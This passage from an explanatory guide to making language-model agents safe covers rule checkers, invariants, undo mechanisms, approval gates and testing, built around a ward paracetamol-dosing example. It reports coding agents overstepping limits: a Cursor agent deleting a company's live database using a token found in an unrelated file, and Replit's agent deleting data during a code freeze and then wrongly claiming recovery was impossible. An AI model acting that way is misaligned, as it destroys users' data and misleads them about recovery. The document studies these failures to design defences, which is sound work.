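The checker that enforces the 4,000 mg limit only compares each proposed action with fixed rules, so it doesn't need to plan well or predict how the patient will feel. It works the same way whether a language model, a planner or a doctor proposed the action.

### Why the model should not check itself

The easiest checker to build is a second call to the same model with the rules in the prompt. Nguyen reports in *VerAct*, an abstract on the website of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, that checking by language models cut performance by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the errors and arithmetic for 33.5%, and checking a dose consists almost entirely of reasoning about time and doing arithmetic. In the VerAct system, the model proposes actions and a conventional program checks them. Across 28,080 episodes with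 four language models, Nguyen reports 80.1% success and no violations, compared with 15.4% success for guardrails based on generated code.

No full paper appears to be public, and the abstract doesn't report how many of the 28,080 episodes used the complete system. The 80.1% may therefore be based on far fewer episodes.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had one model plan, act and check its own actions in simulated customer service. In the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B caught up to 94% of the forbidden actions it proposed but completed fewer than 1% of the tasks without a violation. Checking multiplied its token use by 2.6. In most of the violations, the model had invented a customer or order number. A program could catch these by requiring every such number to appear in an earlier tool result.

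Newer models gain little from a language model judge on some tasks. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 committed 11 violations in 50 airline tasks both with and without a language model judging each action. For GPT-5.4-mini, a judge reduced violations from 29 to 23. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might help, but a short program can do checks such as adding up doses without any model reasoning.

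### From a written rule to a refusal

1. **Write the rule.** Two people should always agree on whether an action breaks it. "At most 4,000 mg of paracetamol in any 24 hours" meets this standard, and "avoid excessive doses" does not. A model can draft rules from a policy document, but people have to check them. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.
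2. **Express it over the state record.** If dose i was mᵢ milligrams at time tᵢ, the total at time t is D(t) = Σ mᵢ over all doses with t − 24 h < tᵢ ≤ t. The rule allows a new dose m if D(t) + m ≤ 4,000. Every term needs a field in the record, and the sum must include the paracetamol in co-codamol.
3. **Compute what the action would do.** Add the proposed action to a copy of the history and test every rule on the result. The other data should come from the record and not from the model's message. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested a check that refuses a change if a database entry has a newer version number than the agent saw. When the check relied on the number in the model's proposal, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions. None did when the software had stored the number itself.
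4. **Reject with a reason.** A useful refusal gives the rule, the figures and a way forward, such as "24-hour total is 4,000 mg; earliest next dose 22:00".
5. **Limit the retries.** After three refusals in a row, Sah and colleagues' software accepted the model's last proposal so that the test could continue. On a ward, this would only delay an overdose. More retries would probably not have helped either. Only 28 episodes reached the limit, one of them succeeded, and the reason for refusal was the same all three times.
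6. **Define the safe fallback.** The designer must decide what happens when the retries run out or the checker crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let an action proceed if their check crashed, to avoid false refusals in a benchmark. The paracetamol system should instead withhold the dose and alert a nurse. For an urgent antibiotic, withholding could be the greater danger, so the fallback should be an immediate call to a doctor.

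A checker can also help a system stop before it runs out of steps or tokens. In *VReAct* (2026), a pilot study with 47 runs, two versions of an agent without checks answered none of ten questions and ran until they reached a step or token limit. A version with checks answered eight and declined the other two.

### Four kinds of rule

| Kind | Ward rule | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | No dose exceeds 1,000 mg | The proposed dose |
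| Running total | At most 4,000 mg in any 24 hours | Every dose in the last 24 hours, from every product |
| Order | A nurse scans the patient's wristband before each dose | The sequence of events in the log |
| Timing | At least four hours between doses | The time of the last dose and a reliable clock |

A rule on single actions is the simplest to write and the easiest to get around. After the checker refuses a dose of 1,500 mg, a model might propose 1,000 mg and then 500 mg. Both doses pass the single-action rule, so the checker needs the timing rule to stop the second dose.

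Order rules can contain a subtler gap. He and colleagues formalise an airline's policy by requiring that, for every cancellation, an earlier check on the same booking found that the passenger had not yet flown. The ward equivalent is:

for every dose d there is a scan w such that w comes before d, w.patient = d.patient and w.match = true

As written, this rule allows one scan on Monday to justify every dose that week. The designer has to add that no other dose comes between the scan w and the dose d.

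Timing rules depend on how the record stores time. On the night the clocks go forward in Britain, doses at 23:00 and 03:00 look four hours apart but are only three hours apart. The program should therefore store times in a standard that ignores clock changes.

Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one, and a checker can't enforce them by refusing actions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a program that approves or refuses actions before they happen can enforce spending caps and withdrawn permissions, but not "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It can't reverse a payment that nobody confirms, and blocking payments in advance would also stop those that someone would have confirmed. On the ward, a checker could refuse the next dose until a nurse has reassessed the patient's pain, but it can't make the nurse do so, which requires an alarm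 and a person who responds to it.

### A fifth dose at 21:00

The patient described earlier had doses at 22:00 on Monday and at 04:00, 10:00 and 16:00 on Tuesday. At 21:00 on Tuesday, the patient is in pain and the model proposes another 1,000 mg. The last dose was five hours ago, so the timing rule allows it. Any dose from the emergency department was at least 24 hours ago and no longer counts.

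A checker that counts from midnight finds three doses, or 3,000 mg, and approves the new one because it brings the total to 4,000 mg. But the patient also had 1,000 mg at 22:00 on Monday, so the new dose would be the fifth in 23 hours and would raise the rolling total from D(21:00) = 4,000 mg to 5,000 mg, which exceeds the limit. A correct checker refuses the dose until 22:00, when Monday's dose leaves the window and the total falls to 3,000 mg.

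The midnight rule could even allow 6,000 mg in 24 hours, as much as the four-hour gap would allow with no daily limit. A patient could have 1,000 mg doses at 11:00, 15:00, 19:00 and 23:00, then at 03:00 and 07:00, without exceeding 4,000 mg on either date. A calendar-day limit can be right elsewhere, as in Ray's use of one for money transfers, where the policy itself may run from midnight to midnight.

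Checking the rolling 24-hour total at each dose keeps every 24-hour period within the limit, because the program counts all the earlier doses in a period when it approves the last one. This fails if a nurse enters an earlier dose late, so the program must recheck any outstanding approvals whenever the dose history changes.

The correct formula still gives the wrong answer if a dose is missing from the record. Suppose the patient took 1,000 mg from their own bag at 20:00 and told nobody. At 22:00 the checker counts 3,000 mg in the window and approves another 1,000 mg. This brings the true total to 5,000 mg, with the last two doses only two hours apart. The ward's rule that counts unconfirmed doses as given doesn't help, because nobody has opened an entry for this one. Something outside the checker has to catch the missing dose, such as a nurse asking about the patient's own medicines.

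### Two permitted actions that together break a limit

An invariant is a statement about the state that must always be true. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000, which their total spending must not exceed. One agent wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase is allowed alone, but together they cost $105,000. If each agent checks the budget before the other has spent anything, both purchases pass.

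In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. A single program with access to the whole state checks proposals one at a time and commits a change only if every invariant would still hold. The invariants hold at the start and every committed change preserves them, so by induction they hold in every state the system can reach. The passage of time can't break the paracetamol limit either, because it only removes doses from the window.

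A system of several agents can also fail when one acts on old information. In a billing example from the same paper, a patient who has long been free of drugs has a detailed drug test on 23 March. On 26 March, a quick test detects opioids and the clinic orders another detailed test. A billing agent without the new result applies the limit of three detailed tests in 90 days. But the positive result has changed the limit to one every seven days, and the two detailed tests are only three days apart, so the payer will refuse the claim.

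Suppose a patient on the ward has a rolling paracetamol total of 3,000 mg. The scheduling model proposes another 1,000 mg while a different system proposes two co-codamol tablets, each containing 500 mg of paracetamol. The checker must handle one proposal first and reserve its 1,000 mg until a nurse gives the dose or cancels it. The second proposal then fails.

Conditions can also change between approval and action. A nurse might receive approval for a dose at 22:00 and be called away, and a colleague might give the patient a dose at 22:10. Zheng and colleagues tested this problem with 16 types of database operation. When they forced a change between the check and the operation, a separate check allowed unsafe operations in 45.5% of decisions, the same rate as no check. Checking the conditions as part of the operation prevented all the unsafe operations that the conditions covered. On the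 ward, the equivalent is repeating the check when the nurse scans the tablet.

### From shields to checkers for language models

Ray traces these programs to the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues described in 2018 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A shield blocks or replaces the learner's unsafe actions. Designers build it from formal safety rules and a simplified model of how the environment responds. The shield uses the model to check what an action could lead to. For example, it can stop a robot from speeding up toward a wall if the robot would then be unable to brake in time.

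Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that shields need knowledge of the environment that language-model agents usually lack. Without a model of the environment, a checker can only test whether the next action breaks a rule, given what has happened so far. That test is enough to enforce a dose limit, because withholding a tablet never raises the total, but it can't detect when a permitted action makes a later violation unavoidable.

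Several recent systems apply written rules to language-model agents. Bensalem and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. Agent-C used a logic solver to enforce rules about the order of actions. Soteria, built by He and colleagues, has rules for each tool's inputs and results, the order of calls and the source of data. For example, one rule requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the booking.

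In Soteria, the model first writes a plan, which a proof tool checks against the rules. A monitor then adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls and blocks it if the resulting sequence would break any rule. The model receives the reason and the remaining steps of its plan. After an approved call, the monitor also checks the tool's result and stops the run if the result does not match the tool's description. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

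| Tasks | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria or a violation | Completed with Soteria, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and commands (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

There were no violations in any of the 207 tasks with any of the four models tested. This is partly by design, because the monitor blocks any action that breaks the written rules, and the researchers count violations of those same rules. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The completion rates are more informative, since a system that refused everything would also have no violations.

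Both the plans and the monitor contributed to the improvement. Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the airline tasks with Soteria's plans alone, but only 38% without a violation. With the monitor as well, it completed 62%, all without violations.

### What the guarantee covers

A correctly programmed checker guarantees that no action passing through it will break a written rule, judged by the recorded state at the moment of action. The guarantee does not cover programming errors in the checker, actions that bypass it, unwritten rules, errors in the record, or changes to the record after the action.

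The checking program enforces only the rules written for it. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their written conditions did not cover, and the check caught none of them. The rules can also be wrong. If a pharmacist enters a limit of 4,000 mg for a patient who needs a lower one because of low body weight, the program will approve doses up to 4,000 mg.

The record must be accurate and current. In the example above, it did not include the patient's own tablets. Sterling likewise relies on other software to record outside events accurately, and the proof does not cover that step.

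Every action must go through the checker. If a nurse can take tablets from a cupboard without scanning them, or a second ordering system can write directly to the chart, the checker limits only the model. Sterling's design allows an authorised person to commit a change that breaks an invariant. A hospital may need such an override, but the log should show who used it and why.

Dantas and colleagues found in their review that the guarantee usually covers one action at a time. Proofs about a whole policy require further assumptions. The guarantee also does not ensure that the patient will receive good treatment.

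### Harms that no simple rule describes

Many serious mistakes on a ward would break none of these rules. A model might keep ordering permitted doses for abdominal pain that needs an operation, or give a frightened patient misleading advice. Ray notes that even a rule against emailing personal information requires a fallible judgement about what a message contains. Reddy and colleagues restrict their method to rules that a program can decide from the current data and the proposed action, which excludes rules that require legal interpretation or human judgement.

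A partial set of rules can still prevent common and serious errors. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures in airline tests, the booking tools carried out forbidden changes, leaving the database wrong without any error message. Four short checks raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found nearly the same gain. In one task, a customer gave false information to obtain a cancellation. The check read the booking record, so the false information did not affect it. Agents with the checks handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while those without them succeeded at most once in 16.

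These benefits depend on the tools lacking such checks. Extra checks brought no improvement in the retail tasks, where the tools already rejected forbidden changes. Simple rules can catch some hospital errors, such as the paracetamol overdoses in the Swiss records.

The checker should still include the rules that can be written, even though the objection is right about its limits. Staff may take "approved" to mean "safe", so the screen should instead show what the program checked, for example "within the recorded dose limits", and leave the clinical judgement to a person.

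### The cost of false refusals

A refusal can also be wrong, and on the ward this may leave a patient in pain. If one of the 100 dosing proposals each day is dangerous, a checker that catches it but also refuses 2% of the safe ones will produce about three refusals a day, two of them wrong. Staff who notice this may start to override refusals without reading them.

Some rules are much less accurate than others, and an average across rules can hide a faulty one. Reddy and colleagues compared refusals with the benchmark's correct solutions. Their cancellation check refused 161 actions, all correctly, but 40 of the 42 refusals by their baggage check blocked an action the correct solution required.

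Checks that are too broad block safe actions. Zheng and colleagues tested checks on actions that were still safe after a change to the system. A check for any change in the system blocked all of these actions, a check for a new version of the relevant entry blocked 80%, and a check of the specific conditions that made the action safe blocked none. A ward checker should therefore test the dose history and the patient's liver condition, and ignore a new telephone number on the same chart.

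The loss from blocking a safe dose also depends on the fallback. If there is a 20% chance that a dose was given but not charted, the rule that counts it as given will block a safe dose in four out of five such cases. According to the earlier loss table, each of these refusals causes a much smaller loss if the nurse telephones the emergency department than if the patient waits until morning.

Even a good checker may reduce the amount of work completed. Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of the file and document tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without it. But more than half of the tasks it completed without Soteria broke a rule, so the number of acceptable results was still higher with Soteria.

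When a rule needs a judge that can make mistakes, the designer must choose between more missed violations and more false refusals. Ray shows that once the judge makes the best use of the information it has, only better information can reduce both. Results from old logs may not predict how the choice will work in practice, because a refusal changes what the model proposes next. The ward should test the complete system on simulated patients, count right and wrong refusals separately for each rule, and repeat the test whenever the model or the rules change.

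## Limiting, delaying and undoing actions

A checker can block only actions that its rules forbid, so some wrong actions will get past it. The damage they do depends on what the model has permission to change, how soon an action takes effect, and whether anyone can reverse it. A designer can control all three without improving the model.

### Sorting actions by how far anyone can undo them

The designer should start by listing every action open to the model and putting each into one of four classes.

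| Class | What a later action can do | Office example | Ward example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state exactly | Rename a file | Change a draft dosing schedule |
| Reversible for a time | Restore it until a deadline or event | Delete a database that the host keeps for 48 hours | Order a dose that no nurse has yet given |
| Compensable | Reduce the harm without restoring the earlier state | Pay a wrong invoice, then obtain a refund | Send a wrong letter to a family doctor, then a correction |
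| Irreversible | Neither, at acceptable cost | Publish a customer's private data | Give the tablet |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves everything as it was (exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id). A program can always cut an agent's text history back to an earlier point, but it can restore only part of the outside world.

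The class depends on the surrounding system as well as the action. Abdelwahab, who works at the cloud company Railway, gives an example in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Until April 2026, a customer who deleted a storage volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, while the same deletion through its programming interface (API) took effect at once.

A deletion is reversible only while a separate copy exists. Neon, which hosted databases for the app-building service Replit, typically kept up to seven days of each database's history, so a customer who noticed a mistake on the eighth day could be too late to undo it. A program should therefore check for a recent copy before each deletion and treat the deletion as irreversible if it finds none. Staff should also practise restoring a copy, since a backup may be unusable.

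Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that even reading a file can be irreversible. Staff can replace a leaked password, but they can't make a patient's leaked diagnosis secret again.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, gave his account in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The table is based on his account, which agrees with Railway's on the token and the deletion call.

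| What happened | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| During a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, the agent met a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume | A program that pauses the run and alerts a person when a credential fails |
| It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file | Secrets stored where the agent cannot read them |
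| Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete live data | A token that works only in staging, or only for domains |
| A single API call deleted the volume, with no confirmation or delay | A 48-hour hold, or an approval gate for deleting live data |
| The backups on the same volume disappeared with it | A backup elsewhere that the same token cannot delete |

The deletion took about nine seconds. The agent's instructions included rules against destructive actions that the user had not requested, but nothing outside the model enforced them. The agent later wrote an explanation listing the rules it had broken. The explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of any action afterward.

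Crane and Railway disagree about the scope of the tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, for a single workspace, project or environment, but the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have prevented this deletion, but one for the live project might not have, because most of the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows.

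More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data, and that PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. By 27 April he had announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that, according to both Crane and Railway's chief executive, the restoration took 30 minutes once the two men were in contact.

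Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups, so the deletion was reversible. PocketOS had no way of knowing this, and Railway's older API route had made its backups look unavailable on screen. Before the database was restored, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings, and the restoration could not undo that. Railway now holds API deletions for 48 hours and also delays the deletion of backups.

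### Replit's false report that recovery was impossible

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, but found no way to enforce it.

The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his later post saying that the rollback had worked. A user might have believed the agent and given up on data that was still there.

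A system should rely on the storage service, never the model, to report damage and recovery options. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among reports that showed how the agent responded to harm, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Among those that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to publicise serious losses, so these figures don't measure how often these outcomes occur in ordinary use.

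Replit now says that its agent cannot modify a live database. The agent reads live data through a read-only copy, and users can test changes on a temporary copy before approving them. If someone removes a whole database, Replit can recover it within seven days.

### The mechanisms and their order

A designer can arrange the protections so that each one deals with what the earlier ones let through.

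1. **Narrow permissions.** Give the model only the data and operations that its task needs. The ward's scheduler can propose a dose, but it has no credential for the medicine cabinet. This works even if nobody notices the model's mistake.
2. **A trial copy.** Let the model work on a copy of the data, with no route to the original.
3. **A preview of effects.** Show what would change, not just the command. "Delete 1,200 customer records" is easier to judge than a line of code.
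4. **Delayed execution.** Hold the action for a fixed time and tell someone who can cancel it. A delay that nobody knows about only postpones the harm.
5. **Soft deletion.** Hide the data immediately and erase them later. This suits private data published by mistake, which staff must take down at once but may need for an investigation.
6. **Snapshots.** Save the state before each change, in a place the model cannot alter.
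7. **Compensating actions.** Pair each outside action with one that limits its effects. If a system books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Database engineers call this the saga pattern.
8. **Approval gates.** Hold whatever remains irreversible until a person releases it.

The gate operates before an action takes place, but it comes last in the design because the other mechanisms reduce the number of actions that need one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then releases those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. A person therefore reviews any action that nobody has classified.

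Restoring a snapshot can cause new errors when an action has had effects outside the system. Suppose a nurse gives a dose at 22:00, and a technician then restores the ward's database to 21:55. The database no longer shows the dose the patient received, so at 22:10 the checker could approve another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring a checkpoint can repeat outside actions unless the system records which effects it has already released. The ward must keep that record where a restoration can't overwrite it.

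Compensating actions can be wrong or come too late. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, in which a language model writes the compensating actions while it plans the work. If the model misunderstood the task, its compensating actions may contain the same mistake. A person should write and test the compensation for any serious action and check how long it remains possible. For example, a hotel may refuse a late cancellation.

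Few systems offer any of these safeguards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory and state in agents, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. The survey says the ability to undo outside effects, such as payments, is even rarer.

### A file system with an undo function

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer of software between an agent and the computer's files. When the agent runs a command, YoloFS stores the changes separately and leaves the original files alone. It then takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, but only the user can make the changes permanent.

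The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. For example, one program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted source files. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, although its prompt did not tell it to look for damage.

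In the remaining three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be a normal part of the process. The user still had to decide on the changes, but the experiment did not test whether real users would have noticed the problem. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. In a large project, three missing files would be easier to overlook.

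Undo also reduced interruptions. YoloFS lets the agent change files inside the project without asking, because the user can reverse those changes later. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code asked the user an average of 0.4 questions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. It succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it.

YoloFS could not have reversed the PocketOS deletion, which took place on Railway's computers. It might have stopped the agent from reading the token. By default, it asks the user about files outside the project folder but not about those inside it, so the result would have depended on where the token was.

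### How many actions a person can approve

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing all of them takes 8.3 hours. If only ten are irreversible and the person reviews only those, the work takes five minutes. The reviewer could spend five minutes on each of the ten and still finish in under an hour.

This saving depends on accurate sorting. If the system wrongly labels 1% of those 990 actions as reversible, about ten irreversible actions a day go ahead without review, which is as many as the reviewer sees.

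Developers' own figures suggest that people who face many permission prompts stop reading them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe commands.

Tests with dangerous commands are better evidence. The software vendor Hyrax describes a test in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures are second-hand, and they support a change that Anthropic was promoting. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them, but they also reject plans for reasons unrelated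 to safety.

The content of the approval prompt also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions. Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different version of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
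|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last version's advantage over the full log may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. The participants had an easier job than real reviewers in some ways, because they made only 12 decisions and unsafe requests were common enough to keep them alert. Even with the best version, they still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

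An approval gate needs its own tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a request. It also describes planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they can do harm. A hospital ward could plant one proposal for an unsafe dose each week and count how many the nurses refuse. If they refuse few, the gate offers little protection, and the designer should treat the model as acting alone.

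Sorting helps the ward less than it helps a software company, because all 100 of the ward's daily doses are irreversible. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take 50 minutes a day. The ward can combine approval with the bedside scan that nurses already do, and ask for a longer review only when something is unusual, such as an open entry in the record or a recent move from another department.

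### Actions that nobody can take back

Sent emails and published messages may be impossible to reverse, so *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval before irreversible actions outside the system. A designer can often limit the size of a mistake even when it can't be undone. A hospital that must write to 10,000 patients can send ten letters first and wait for replies. A company can cap an agent's daily payments, since recipients may not agree to return the money.

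Doctors cannot always reverse an overdose, and nothing can undo a death caused by a weapon. The strongest limit on a model used with weapons is to let it only advise and give it no means of using force. The person who decides may still approve its advice out of habit, especially when time is short.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. A 48-hour hold on deleting a database causes few problems, but the same hold on an urgent antibiotic could kill a patient. YoloFS denies access to a file if the user does not answer in time, which is sensible when the file contains a password, but denying the antibiotic by default would be dangerous.

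A series of small reversible steps can produce an irreversible result. An agent might shorten how long a company keeps backups, switch off the off-site copy and then delete a database. Someone could reverse either settings change, but once both are in place, the deletion is permanent. A system that classified the deletion at the start of the day would still list it as reversible, so it needs to classify each action again just before carrying it out.

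In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, which contain private data. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. A check of the last step finds nothing wrong, because the auditor has permission to receive files and the file's name looks ordinary. Their monitor, which records which files each new file came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked suspicious actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

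On the ward, a model might cancel a reminder to obtain the emergency department's chart, mark the question about an earlier dose as closed, and then propose another tablet. Staff could reverse both changes to the record, but they could not undo the dose once a nurse had given the tablet. The approval screen should therefore list every change that affected whether the dose was allowed, going back to the last time a person reviewed the case.

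## Testing the whole system and deciding how far to trust it

A builder who has added a state record, a checker and approval gates still has to test how well they work together. Measuring only the share of cases that end well is not enough, because a bad decision can end well by luck. If one in five patients from the emergency department has had an uncharted dose, a model that always gives the 01:00 tablet without asking will stay within the limit four times out of five. A test that recorded only outcomes would score the model at 80% and would not show that it never asks.

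### Successes that broke the rules

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It used GPT-5 to read the transcripts and disqualify any run in which the tested model broke or misstated a policy, invented data, claimed an action it had not taken, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered.

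| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: without a violation | Airline: all successes | Airline: without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved a violation. In retail, Mistral ranks above Kimi on ordinary success but below it when violations count against the models. The researchers ran each task four times. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks on all four attempts, but it completed only 24% on all four with no violations.

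GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as other models'. However, the researchers read all 131 disqualified airline successes and agreed with 94% to 95% of the verdicts. That check would not reveal violations GPT-5 had missed. The stricter score also gives an unanswered question the same weight as a forbidden refund, so a hospital would want to count violations by severity.

### Scoring each decision

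Kingston and colleagues scored every decision in five small games with hidden information. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral NeMo) made about 1.2 million decisions against four kinds of opponent. After each action, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask the model how likely each possible hidden state was. They compared the answer with the correct belief about an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, which they calculated with the CFR+ solver.

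They measured the gap by total variation distance:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of state x under the two beliefs. The distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one belief into the other. It is 0 when the beliefs are identical and 1 when no state has positive probability under both. If the correct probability of a missing dose is 20% and the model's estimate is 45%, the distance is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25.

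Without any memory of earlier hands, the three models' answers were an average distance of 0.250 to 0.288 from the correct answer. All three did better than a player who gave every possibility the same probability, which would have scored 0.34 to 0.35, but worse than a player who kept its starting belief and ignored all later evidence.

The models' actions were a best response to their own stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choices. Some of this agreement was accidental, because a model that always makes the same move will sometimes happen to choose the best response. The solver varied its action in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, and in 10 of these the model always made the same move. In the combinations where a model mostly responded to the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo fell 4 points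 below it.

The prompt for the belief described an opponent that nobody could exploit, and the prompt for the action didn't describe the opponent at all, so a model may have been answering two slightly different questions. These are also small models without extended reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

The rule for withholding scores is useful for models of any size. Kingston and colleagues withhold a belief score if there are fewer than 30 usable decisions, if the answers are malformed, or if the run can't show that the model responds to the situation. For example, a run fails if the model plays the same action and states the same belief throughout while the correct belief changes. They accepted 123 of 180 scores. Most of the 57 they withheld came from runs in which the model never saw two different situations from the same seat.

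A ward can score decisions in a similar way without a solver. The builder removes doses from some charts and so knows the right belief for each one, and the loss table gives the best action for that belief. The test needs cases where giving, withholding and asking are each correct, because a system that always asks would get a perfect score on a set of only doubtful charts.

### Checking every state of a small policy

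Sampling can miss a rare situation, but a builder can check every situation if the task is small enough. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb did this with five open models of about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

1. Write down the task's states, its actions and the probability of each result.
2. Describe the starting state in a prompt, ask the model for an action, and have a program read the reply.
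3. Add every state that this action could lead to, and query the model in each new one. Continue until no new states appear.
4. With the model's choices fixed, only chance determines what happens next. Use a program called a model checker to calculate the exact probability of ever reaching a bad state.

One task was Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 icy squares on which the player moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time. Four of the models had a 96% to 98% chance of falling through a hole, compared with 18% for a program trained by reinforcement learning. Mistral had no risk of falling, but its choices kept it on four squares, so it could never reach the goal, which is at least six moves from the start. A builder should therefore prove both that a system avoids harm and that it can do its job.

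In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. In a simplified stock market, Llama 3.2 had a 15% chance of going bankrupt, three models had none, and the fifth did not finish within the five-hour limit. The trained programs had no risk in either task. Gross and colleagues used simple, untuned prompts, so better ones might have improved the models' results.

The method requires the model's action to depend only on the current state. In a ReAct loop, each different history would count as a separate state, but rebuilding the prompt from the state record at every step avoids this. If the ward gives 1,000 mg doses on the hour, only 2,416 patterns of doses over 24 hours obey both dosing rules. At one query a second, a builder could check them all in about 40 minutes.

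The number of states grows quickly as the record becomes more realistic. Adding three values for liver condition, eleven pain scores and ten weight bands brings the total to 797,280 states, which would take more than nine days to query. Free-text notes make a complete check impossible. The researchers also fixed the random seed so that each prompt always produced the same reply, but a hosted commercial model's replies may vary. The proof applies to the written description of the task, which needs its own acceptance test.

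### What a run of clean trials shows

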